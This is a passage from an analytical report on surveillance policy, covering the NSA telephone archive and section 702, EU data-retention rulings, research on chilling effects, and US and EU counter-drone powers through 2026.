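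Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive measure can be justified without proof that it has already stopped an attack. Officials had sometimes used the archive to reassure themselves that foreign plotters had no contacts in the United States, and seven years is a short time to judge protection against rare events. However, the board found that investigators could obtain most of what they needed with ordinary requests about particular suspects, which weakens this argument.

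Bergen and colleagues studied how investigations began into 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism offences since the 2001 attacks and who had links to al-Qaeda or sympathised with it. Most began with informants, tips from families and communities, or other conventional methods. The telephone archive started the investigations of at most four people (1.8%). Section 702 accounted for 4.4%, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified power for another 1.3%. Public records did not show how the investigations of 62 people began. Without them, the NSA's total share rises from 7.5% to about 10% (17 of 163).

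The study has serious limits, and a critic on Lawfare, a website about national security law, called it "fatally flawed". Prosecutors often keep secret surveillance out of court papers, and plots broken up abroad may produce no American defendants. The study also mainly attributes each case to whatever started the investigation, so it can miss surveillance that helped later. It is better evidence of how American prosecutions begin than of how many attacks the NSA helped to prevent. Its finding on the telephone archive is better supported than the rest, because the board reached much the same conclusion from the classified files.

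### Why section 702 did better

In July 2014 the same board published a second report, on section 702, and this time found the programme valuable. It reviewed roughly 50 cases. In about 20, section 702 had supported an existing investigation, and in about 30 it had first alerted officials to an unknown terrorist or plot. The board counted well over 100 arrests. Around 40 of the cases took place entirely abroad, which helps explain why a study of people charged in the United States found so much less.

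In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, sent it an urgent request for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified him and disrupted his plan to bomb the New York subway. The telephone archive contributed only an additional phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI already suspected.

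Outsiders cannot check most of these cases, and the agencies chose which ones to present. But the board had rejected the same agencies' claims about the archive six months earlier, which makes its favourable judgement more credible. Base rates would also predict the difference in results, because terrorists are far more common among selected foreign targets than among all American telephone customers.

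The board judged the collection as a whole favourably, but the searches for Americans within it need a separate defence. In a 2023 report, a majority of the board said the FBI had made close to five million such searches from 2019 to 2022, with little evidence of their value. Two members disagreed with the majority's approach. By then the public knew of several abuses. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) recounts that analysts had improperly looked up political figures and people connected with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021. In one search, an analyst looked up more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government reviewers decided that only eight had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

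Congress tightened the rules for these searches in 2024, requiring agents to record their reasons and get approval. The official count fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, but part of that drop may reflect searches that went uncounted. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports tighter limits, Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 that an FBI filtering tool let agents search the data without the searches being counted, tracked or audited. The surveillance court described the problem in a March 2025 opinion, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released that September (ODNI, 2025). The court objected to agencies' search tools again in March 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The American Prospect.

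In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in New York went further, holding that the Constitution requires a warrant to search section 702 data for an American's messages, even though the government intercepted them lawfully (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*). The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because agents had relied in good faith on the existing rules. Other courts need not follow the decision.

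The board has since lost much of its capacity to investigate. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs to issue reports as a board.

### A hundred million dollars for two leads

The surveillance court had been approving the telephone archive since 2006, but until August 2013 it had not written an opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme. The ACLU's lawsuit then let a public court hear both sides. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. It called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

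Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month. The records stayed with the telephone companies, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two steps of a suspect. The new programme used the same basic technique with less data, so it was a good test of whether a narrower measure could work.

The programme was not effective either. In February 2020 the oversight board reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI vetted a person after one of them but took no further action, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation after the other.

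That is $50 million for each new lead. If the investigation was the programme's only benefit, the investigation would have needed a one-in-five chance of preventing an attack as costly as the $500 million Boston Marathon bombing to justify the programme's cost. Very few investigations can be worth that much, although the public does not know how this one ended.

The companies had also sent the NSA records that it had no right to receive. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had collected under the programme since 2015, because it could not separate the lawful records from the others. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, after its managers found that the results no longer justified the cost and legal trouble. It is unusual for an agency to give up a surveillance programme like this. Higgs would expect an agency to defend a programme it runs, but this one was a small part of the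 NSA's work and had become an embarrassment.

### European courts and data retention

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the EU's data retention directive. On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared it invalid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help, even if some criminals avoided the covered services. But they found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary.

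The court objected mainly that the directive applied to everyone, including people without even a remote link to crime. The directive made no exception for people with a duty of confidentiality, such as lawyers. It did not require a court or independent body to approve police requests, and it required companies to keep all data for at least six months, whether or not the data were likely to be useful. The judges added that people might feel under constant surveillance when companies kept their data without telling them.

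The court did not try to count solved crimes, whereas the American board had tried to count disrupted plots. The court could therefore decide despite poor evidence, but it left open how much its ruling would hinder the police. Germany provided a rough test. Its constitutional court had struck down the German retention law in March 2010, and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg then compared the share of crimes that police solved before and after. They found no measurable fall. But the law had been in force for only about two years and call data matter in a small share of crimes, so the comparison could easily have missed a fall in the solution rate for a rare offence.

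Many governments kept their own retention laws after the directive was struck down. In 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the court ruled that EU law also prevented countries from ordering general retention to fight crime. Governments objected strongly, and several asked the court whether security could justify an exception. In October 2020, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others, the court kept the general ban but set out several kinds of retention that countries could order. A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling widened one of them in 2024.

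| What companies keep | What the court allows |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data, to fight crime | Forbidden, even for serious crime |
| The same data, during a genuine and serious threat to national security | Permitted for a limited period, which can be renewed, with independent review |
| Traffic and location data for selected people or places | Permitted for serious crime |
| Everyone's internet (IP) addresses | Permitted for serious crime since 2020, and for any crime since 2024 if storage rules prevent detailed profiles |
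| Customers' names and contact details | Permitted for any crime |

The national security exception is easy to stretch. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court ruled that the threat to the country was serious enough to justify a year of general retention, and the government then renewed the order annually. A government can probably truthfully say every year that terrorism remains a serious and foreseeable threat, so an exception designed for emergencies may never end. Higgs's theory predicts this kind of outcome. Annual renewal does at least give opponents a regular chance to challenge the evidence in court.

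The 2024 ruling concerned a French agency that warns people who share films and music illegally. The court let it match IP addresses to names without a judge's approval in most cases, provided that officials could not use the data to work out details of people's private lives. The judges reasonably argued that an IP address may be the only way to trace an online offence, and that the storage rules reduce the intrusion. But the retention directive had followed terrorist bombings, and eighteen years after its adoption the court was allowing general retention of one kind of data for use in copyright cases, which most people did not have in mind in 2005.

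The stricter rulings also had drawbacks. Irish police had used retained telephone data to help convict Graham Dwyer of murdering a woman, and in 2022 the European court confirmed that general retention was unlawful even for investigating murder. Ireland's Supreme Court still upheld his conviction in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on new EU-wide retention rules, eleven years after the European court annulled the old ones.

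### Do people change what they read?

Surveillance may also discourage lawful behaviour, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Researchers could look for this effect after the Snowden disclosures, because millions of people learned about the surveillance within a few days.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban, which he took from a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media. He fitted a trend to the months before June 2013 and tested whether traffic then departed from it. Views had been rising, but they dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then continued to decline. In a separate survey, people said which articles they would worry about the government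 knowing they had read, and the drop was larger for those articles.

With only 32 monthly totals, a few unusual months can change the result. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the following months look low. Penney dropped the article on Hamas because a war in Gaza had distorted its traffic, but news events affect the other articles too. The counts also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, whose growing use could explain a gradual decline but not a sudden one.

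Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. The first version, from 2014, covered 282 search terms in 11 countries. Marthews and Tucker asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for terms with high ratings fell by about 2.2 percentage points compared with the others. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects, such as medical problems.

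This design is stronger than Penney's because it compares risky terms with harmless ones over the same period and covers several countries. But Google publishes an index of relative popularity rather than the number of searches. Some people may also have moved to a search engine they trusted more, in which case they lost a convenient service but could still find the information.

In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants about government surveillance and then asked whether they would discuss American air strikes online. The reminder made some people less willing to express an opinion that they thought was unpopular. Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random, so this is good evidence that it caused the change, but what people say they would do in a survey is much weaker evidence that they stay silent in real life. *Privacy Behaviors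 After Snowden* (2015), by Sören Preibusch, then at Microsoft, reported little lasting change in people's privacy behaviour and found that interest in the subject faded quickly despite continuing news coverage.

The chilling effect is probably real but much smaller for most people than Penney's figures suggest. A small average effect can still include large effects on a few people, such as a journalist whose source stops calling. Chilling effects are also only part of the harm to privacy. People changed their behaviour because they found out about the surveillance, so measuring chilling effects alone would miss almost all the harm the NSA's programmes did while they were secret.

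### Section 215 expires

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it nine times, sometimes for only a few weeks, and it lapsed for a day or two in June 2015 before the USA Freedom Act restored it. The pattern up to then fits the ratchet well, because each deadline led to a debate that nearly always ended in renewal.

The section 215 power expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and a Senate amendment to require a warrant for records of people's web browsing fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. Trump then threatened to veto the bill, and the House abandoned it. Congress has not restored the power. For new investigations, the FBI went back to the much narrower rule of 1998. It can still use section 215 for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the power expired.

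This formally restored the law as it stood before 2001, which the ratchet does not predict. But it took more than eighteen years, and the NSA had already stopped its telephone programme. The FBI had substitutes, including national security letters and grand jury subpoenas, and agencies were buying data from commercial brokers. An advisory panel told the director of national intelligence in 2022 that such purchases could include sensitive information about almost everyone, which officials could once obtain only through targeted surveillance. The end of section 215 therefore shows that a legal power can shrink, but it does not show that the government now collects less data.

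### Section 702 expires and continues

Section 702 also began with an expiry date, and Congress renewed it repeatedly.

| When Congress acted | Decision | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created the power | December 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | December 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | December 2023 |
| December 2023 | Added a short extension to the annual defence bill | April 2024 |
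| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Passed short extensions | 12 June 2026 |

The number of foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. Later renewals were harder to pass. In 2024, supporters of the programme defeated opponents' proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans, but had to accept a short renewal term in exchange, as Lawfare noted. An expiry date can therefore have some effect even when lawmakers keep renewing a power, because supporters must offer something each time.

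A Senate vote to begin debate on renewing the law failed on 5 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Rand Paul, whose objection had ended the chemical-plant programme three years earlier, was one of the Republicans who voted against it. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reported that Republicans had been close to a deal with Democrats until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats had already accused Pulte of using his housing post against Trump's opponents. On 11 June the House rejected a final short extension and left for a recess, and the law expired the next day.

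Section 702 lapsed largely because of distrust of the people who would run it and an unresolved dispute over warrants, not because Congress had decided that it had failed. Axios noted that it contributed to more than half of the president's daily intelligence briefings. According to ABC News, US officials believe it contributed to the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in a drone strike in 2022. The share of briefings measures how much officials use the information, not how much harm it prevents, but it makes the programme much harder to dismiss than the telephone archive.

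Very little changed on 12 June, because the 2008 law keeps existing court authorisations in force until they run out, and the surveillance court had issued new ones in March. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported the court's approval, citing three unnamed people. The Brennan Center dates the approval to 17 March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The government had not published the court's order by 22 June, when the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) appeared, but that analysis states that authorisations can last up to a year, which is consistent with the 2027 date.

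Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, warned before the lapse that companies might go to court and that some collection could stop, according to News From The States. The law gives companies little reason to go to court, because they keep their protection from lawsuits while they comply and risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse (Michigan Public, 2026). A court had also already ruled against Yahoo, which refused to obey an order in 2008, during a gap between the previous surveillance law and section 702.

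These transition rules weaken the expiry date as a limit on surveillance. They sensibly stop a dispute in Congress from suddenly cutting off an investigation, but they also allow lawmakers to let a power expire without finding out what happens when the surveillance stops. When the authorisations run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it monitors with the help of American companies, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In recent years the court has approved such orders for fewer than 2,000 targets annually, so they could not easily replace a programme with 292,000 targets.

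The government would still have other options. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that a lapse would be "no big deal" because agencies could use their remaining powers to collect intelligence on foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 6 June to have officials draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. That would return the programme to roughly its position in 2001, when it rested on a president's order instead of a statute.

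Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and supporters of the programme began trying to renew it before the new Congress met. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Congress had used the same method in December 2023. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them. By 20 November Congress had not renewed the law, and the authorisations had less than four months left.

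## Counter-drone powers, 2015 to 2026

On 1 July 2026, nineteen days after section 702 expired, state and local police in the United States gained the power to intercept a type of communication without a warrant. After a short online course, officers can pick up and decode a drone's radio signals. After longer training, they can jam, seize or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat. Governments began to restrict drones in earnest around 2015. By then, shops were selling drones with cameras for several hundred dollars, and in January 2015 a hobbyist accidentally crashed one on the White House lawn.

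### What cheap drones can do

The clearest evidence of the danger comes from wars. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In Ukraine, both armies use small explosive drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and by most estimates drones now cause the majority of casualties. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones hidden in lorries.

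That operation took a state agency about eighteen months to prepare. Outside war zones, terrorists have used drones far less than guns, knives and vehicles, although there have been serious attempts. In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas, injuring several soldiers but not Maduro.

Smuggling into prisons is much more common. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons also reports a rise in flights carrying drugs, weapons and phones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Prisons are well suited to monitoring because they don't move and hardly anyone has a lawful reason to fly over one at night, so a large share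 of the drones detected there belong to smugglers.

The danger around airports comes largely from carelessness. In January 2025, a hobby drone punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires and put it out of service for several days. A collision with an airliner could be far worse, so airports often stop flights when someone reports a drone.

### Sightings without drones

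Reports of drones repeatedly closed the runway at Gatwick, near London, between 19 and 21 December 2018. The closures lasted about 33 hours and disrupted roughly 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police considered 109 of the 129 sightings credible, partly because the witnesses included a pilot and airport staff. But nobody produced a clear photograph, and the police acknowledged that some witnesses may have seen a police drone. The investigation ended after nine months without a suspect. Officers had arrested a local couple, who were innocent, and the force later paid them £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. In 2021 Parliament gave police powers to stop and search people for drones. The government had proposed these powers before the Gatwick closure.

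From mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious lights in the night sky. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and decided that about 100 needed further investigation. Federal agencies attributed the sightings they had examined to lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes. By then the FAA had banned drone flights over parts of New Jersey, and the FBI was warning people to stop pointing lasers at suspected drones, because some were piloted aircraft and the lasers endangered their pilots.

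Europe's alarm began on 9 September 2025, when around 23 drones entered Polish airspace. Poland blamed Russia. Thirteen days later, Copenhagen airport stopped flights for four hours after reports of drones, causing at least 109 cancellations and 51 diversions, according to Paternoster and Schumann's *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*. A Danish police inspector said the operator appeared to be "a capable actor", and the prime minister said she could not rule out Russia.

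Poulsen (2026), in *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*, reported that after nine months of investigation the Copenhagen police could neither confirm nor deny that drones had flown over the airport. The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts about the sightings of that September. None of the eight that had reached a conclusion could say with certainty that illegal drones had been flying, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

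The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 drone reports from 11 countries between August and November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* summarises the results. Four cases, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, involved confirmed Russian drones. In 40 cases, nobody could verify that there had been a drone. The summary attributes at least 14 more to aircraft, helicopters, ships or stars, but it also describes a map showing 11 such objects and three hobby or tourist drones. If those are the same 14 cases, seven of the 18 explained sightings were drones.

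An unverified drone may still have been real. The engineer David Bacci told Paternoster and Schumann that many drones are too small for standard radar to detect. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, treats the flights over the country's airports in November 2025 as genuine. *Security*, part of its annual report, lists 46 events involving unauthorised drones that year, up from eight in 2024, and links 24 of them to the November wave. Michel Liégeois, a professor of international relations, argued that so many flights in such a short time had to be coordinated, because people across Europe would not all have decided to do the same thing at once. But sightings could also have increased because people read the same news and started looking for drones.

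Official counts of drone incidents rose much more slowly than reported airport disruptions. German air traffic control recorded 192 drone disturbances in 2025, up 36% from 141 the year before, and Danish controllers reported 107 illegal flights, up 16% from 92. The 2025 counts do not quite cover the full year. Paternoster and Schumann found that publicly reported disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. There were probably more drones, but airports and journalists had also become quicker to react to them.

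This is a good argument for better detection at airports, even for someone who doubts that Russia was responsible. Suppose a closure delays 20,000 passengers by five hours each, and their time is worth €20 an hour, for a total loss of €2 million. A detection system costing €1 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such closure every two years, and it could do that simply by showing that a light in the sky was a helicopter. But a sensor that misses small drones cannot rule out that one is there.

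### When detection means interception

Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a drone without intercepting any messages. Other sensors pick up and decode the radio signals between the drone and its controller. They can often identify the drone, track it and show where its operator is, which is what the police most want to know. The signals may also include live video.

The Congressional Research Service explains that two American laws restricting telephone surveillance may also apply when police intercept signals to detect or track a drone. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the content of communications, and the Pen/Trap Statute restricts collecting signalling data, such as the numbers a telephone dials. Jamming a drone or taking control of it may break other laws, including those against hacking and destroying aircraft.

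A sensor of this kind cannot distinguish hostile drones from others in advance. In their July joint rule for state and local police, the departments of homeland security and justice acknowledge that finding a threat may require processing the control signals of every drone in range (DHS and DOJ, 2026). A wedding photographer, a roof inspector and a journalist therefore go through the same check as an attacker. The check usually reveals only where someone stood for half an hour, which is far less than a year of telephone records would reveal, but that may still be sensitive at a demonstration.

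### Remote ID

Remote ID reduces the need for interception by making drones identify themselves. The FAA finished its rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024. A drone must continuously broadcast an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast. The owner's name stays in the FAA's register, which police can consult.

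The register dates from December 2015 and covers drones over 250 grams and lighter ones flown for work. In May 2017 a court struck it down for hobbyists because Congress had barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored it seven months later.

The FAA first proposed that drones also send their data over the internet to private companies, which would have kept a record of almost every flight. It dropped the idea after receiving more than 50,000 comments, many of them hostile, and required only a local broadcast, which is lost unless somebody nearby records it. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the rule against a privacy challenge, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open have little expectation of privacy about their location. The judges left open a future challenge if the government used the data to track somebody over time.

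Remote ID works rather like a number plate and has the same weakness, since people planning a crime have the least reason to display one. It can still help by reducing the number of drones that police have to check. Suppose 100 drones fly near a stadium in a month, one of them is hostile, and 95 identify themselves. Police can then concentrate on the other five. If the hostile drone is among them, the base rate of hostile drones among those police check rises from one in 100 to one in five. The main drawback for owners is that strangers can find them too, including a neighbour who is angry about the noise.

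### Federal powers, 2018 to 2025

The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 let the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice detect, track, seize and destroy drones that threatened certain facilities and events, without a warrant and without regard to the wiretap, hacking and aircraft laws. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the act allowed the government to intercept signals and destroy property without a judge's approval, and that officials could use it to stop people from filming them. They had in mind the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, when the FAA restricted flights over the town. Recordings later showed that local police wanted to keep news helicopters away.

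A judge cannot approve every decision about a drone that may reach a crowded stadium within a minute. That justifies acting without a warrant in the moment, but it does not justify letting officials freely keep or reuse the signals afterwards. The act did set a 180-day limit on keeping most records.

It also had a sunset clause, which would have ended the powers in October 2022. Congress repeatedly extended them for short periods over the next three years, usually in spending bills. Supporters also wanted to give local police similar powers, and the New Jersey sightings strengthened their case. In December 2024 Senate leaders tried to pass such a bill without a vote, but Rand Paul objected. He had also objected to renewing the chemical-plant programme.

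A year later, Congress included the SAFER SKIES Act in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The act gave state and local police and prison services their own counter-drone powers until 31 December 2031. It also extended the Department of Homeland Security's powers until 30 September 2031, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, a summary for airport managers.

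The change in federal powers has had less public attention than the powers of state and local agencies, but it may matter more. The 2018 act covered threats to particular facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two federal departments may now act when it is "necessary to enforce the law" or protect the public. Almost any police work fits that description. State and local agencies may act only against credible threats to people, property, large events, critical infrastructure and prisons.

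### The rule for state and local police

The July 2026 rule divides these powers into two tiers.

| | Detection and warning | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| What officers may do | Find, identify and track a drone, and warn its operator | Also jam it, take control of it or destroy it |
| Training | Online course | Two-week residential course, shorter for prison staff |
| Notice to federal agencies | A plan, filed before the operation | 30 days' notice, and a plan seven days before |
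| Notice to air traffic control | None | Within five minutes of activation |
| Reporting | Every six months | Within 48 hours as well |

Detectors that transmit radio waves need the same advance notice as jammers. Officers trained only in detection may not interfere with a drone, even in an emergency. Fully trained officers may skip the advance notice if somebody's life is in immediate danger, but must report what they did within two hours. The federal agencies that receive the notice do not approve or reject operations, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise equipment that transmits.

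Before interfering with a drone, officers must reasonably conclude that it poses a credible threat, and they must use the least disruptive method that will work. They may not bring it down if that would endanger the public more than the drone does. A trained operator can refuse a superior's order to act, and the agency may not punish a refusal made in good faith. The rules on method and public danger resemble two steps of the proportionality test, but a police officer applies them in seconds and no court reviews the decision beforehand.

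Six federal agencies maintain two lists of equipment. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), written for security professionals, reports that one covers approved types of technology and the other covers specific products, with 21 products from seven suppliers in July. Until the product list covers a type of technology, police can use any product of that type. The product list is on an FBI portal for law enforcement (FCC, 2026), which makes it hard for outsiders to find out what the equipment can collect.

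Police must delete intercepted control signals when they no longer need them, and after 180 days at most. They can keep the signals longer for an investigation or prosecution, a lawsuit, a continuing security operation, or because another law requires it. The agency decides for itself whether an exception applies and must tell the FBI within 30 days. It reviews records kept for a security operation every 90 days. Each agency must also keep a searchable audit trail for at least six years, showing when and why it used its powers and what happened to the data.

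The restrictions on reuse are fairly strong. Police may pass on intercepted control signals only for action concerning the drone flight that prompted the operation, or for aviation safety. They may not buy signals that a private company intercepted unlawfully, so they cannot easily use data brokers to get around the rule.

But the 180-day limit covers only data that would otherwise fall under the wiretap laws. It does not cover radar tracks, camera footage or "pattern data" (anonymous statistics about drone activity). The statistics are fairly harmless if they stay anonymous. But a camera pointed at the sky over a stadium also records the car park, and the rule sets no time limit on that footage.

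The First Amendment clause bars police from using these powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising rights such as free speech. The word "solely" weakens the clause, because an agency can usually find a second reason. Firmer provisions require police to minimise the information they collect at protests, and bar them from building records on people for taking part or counting protected activity as evidence of a threat. But police may count flying in restricted airspace as such evidence. If the FAA restricted the airspace over a protest, as it did in Ferguson, police could treat a journalist's drone as a threat just for flying there.

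Enforcement is weakest for the privacy rules. An agency that knowingly skips the required coordination with federal authorities faces fines of up to $100,000 for each violation, but there is no such fine for breaking the privacy rules. The government can audit the agency and suspend its powers, though the rule gives drone owners and protesters no new right to sue.

### Comments after the fact

The rule took effect on 1 July 2026, five days before the departments published it in the official register and more than two months before public comments closed on 4 September. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the departments justified skipping the usual consultation by citing urgent safety needs and the 180 days that Congress had given them. That deadline had passed two weeks before the rule took effect. The football World Cup, which was already under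 way, gave them a better argument. By 20 June, ten days into the tournament, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drones entering restricted airspace around the American venues. An incursion means only that a drone was in the wrong place, and most of the operators were probably careless, but these figures are still much better evidence than people's reports of lights in the sky.

The FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies in mitigation by July and expects to train about 150 people a year. At that rate, fewer than 900 will have been trained by the end of 2031, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. Detection will spread much faster. The detection course takes about 90 minutes and ends with a 20-question test. An FBI official quoted by ASIS International expects most agencies to choose detection alone, because a mitigation operation often costs around $500,000. The safety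 rules therefore severely limit how many officers can bring down a drone, while hardly limiting how many can intercept its signals.

Demand for more training is already strong. In October, 29 governors of both parties asked for more places at the FBI's training centre, regional courses, a fuller programme for prison staff and wider access for the National Guard (Walsh, 2026). Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, also want more training sites, and ask the government to confirm that the wiretap laws don't stop power stations and other private sites from using radio detectors that collect only flight data.

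Crenshaw and Roberti see an inconsistency in the FAA's May 2026 proposal, which would let such sites apply for bans on drones overhead if the sites can receive Remote ID. They argue that Remote ID will miss the drones that matter most. They have a point, but their solution would extend radio monitoring to companies, which don't have to follow the rule on deletion and reuse that applies to police officers.

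The programme is also gaining the kind of supporters Higgs described. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense* tells security installers that the act is a "massive opportunity", with $500 million of federal money for counter-drone work in 2026 and 2027. Unusually, the programme also faces organised opposition. CTIA, which represents mobile phone companies, asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions and disputed the FCC's reading of what counts as jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Mobile companies have an interest in keeping jammers away from their networks, but that gives them no particular reason to object to interception.

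### Europe's 100-gram threshold

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) appeared on 11 February, five months after the Copenhagen closure. It proposed registration and Remote ID for all drones over 100 grams to improve "the identification and accountability of drone operations" (quoted in DroneLife, 2026). The Commission promised a package of legal changes by the end of September, according to Unmanned Airspace.

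The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published draft amendments on 18 September. This only partly met the timetable, because the draft was still a proposal with no date for taking effect. Fred (2026) explained the details for French hobbyists in *Réglementation européenne*. Operators would have to prove their identity before registering, with an electronic identity card or a bank check, which amounts to a know-your-customer check for flying. Registration would become compulsory at 100 grams instead of 250.

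The news site DroneXL (2026) warned that the plan would bring nearly every camera drone in Europe into mandatory registration, training and Remote ID. The change would be smaller for registration than for Remote ID, because most owners of camera drones already have to register, whatever the drone weighs. The draft would abolish that rule, exempting the very lightest models from registration. Manufacturers sell many popular drones at 249 grams, just under the old limit. Criminal chemists similarly design precursors to fall outside a list, but the drone manufacturers and their customers are obeying the law.

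In an earlier article on the February plan, DroneXL supported better detection but objected that registration does not stop hostile actors. Registration won't stop anyone working for a foreign government, but it may still deter careless owners and help police find them. Remote ID can also reduce the number of drones that need checking, as at the stadium. The draft would delay that benefit by exempting many older models. If drones sold before the change can keep flying without a signal, the absence of a signal will prove very little for several years.

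Registration and Remote ID for light drones therefore impose a small burden and bring a small benefit. A 150-gram drone can carry almost nothing, so the case for including it depends on preventing airport closures. The evidence so far that such drones have caused closures is poor. The identity check is harder to justify for somebody flying a small drone in a field, unless false registrations turn out to be common.

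### Detection through mobile networks

The Commission is also exploring a system that could cover whole countries. On 12 November 2026 it invited governments and telecommunications companies to propose tests of drone detection through mobile networks. The European Commission's *Commission invites feedback on deploying cellular-based dual-use drone detection capacity* describes two methods. Operators would use artificial intelligence to find drones connected to a mobile network, and would use the network's signals to detect unconnected drones in the air, much as radar does. The Commission may later offer funding for trials.

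Because the mobile masts already exist, Europe would not need a separate sensor at every airport and power station. Using existing masts also makes this the proposal most likely to spread to other uses, since they stand wherever people live, while airport radar points at the sky around an airport. To pick out the connected drones, a network would presumably also have to examine how ordinary phones move. A network that can sense drones may also be able to sense cars or people on foot, depending on how engineers build it.

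European courts have already restricted general retention of phone location data, and the same reasoning could apply if companies stored what these systems collect. A narrower design would operate only around listed sites and would discard all data except those on objects in flight before anything left the mast. Those choices are easiest to make before the trials begin. The Commission is already funding related equipment. *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October it added €130 million for drones and counter-drone systems at the EU's borders. That took its home affairs funding for surveillance and counter-drone technology past half a billion euros.

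## The argument for near-total surveillance and the evidence on AI-enabled attacks, 2018 to 2026

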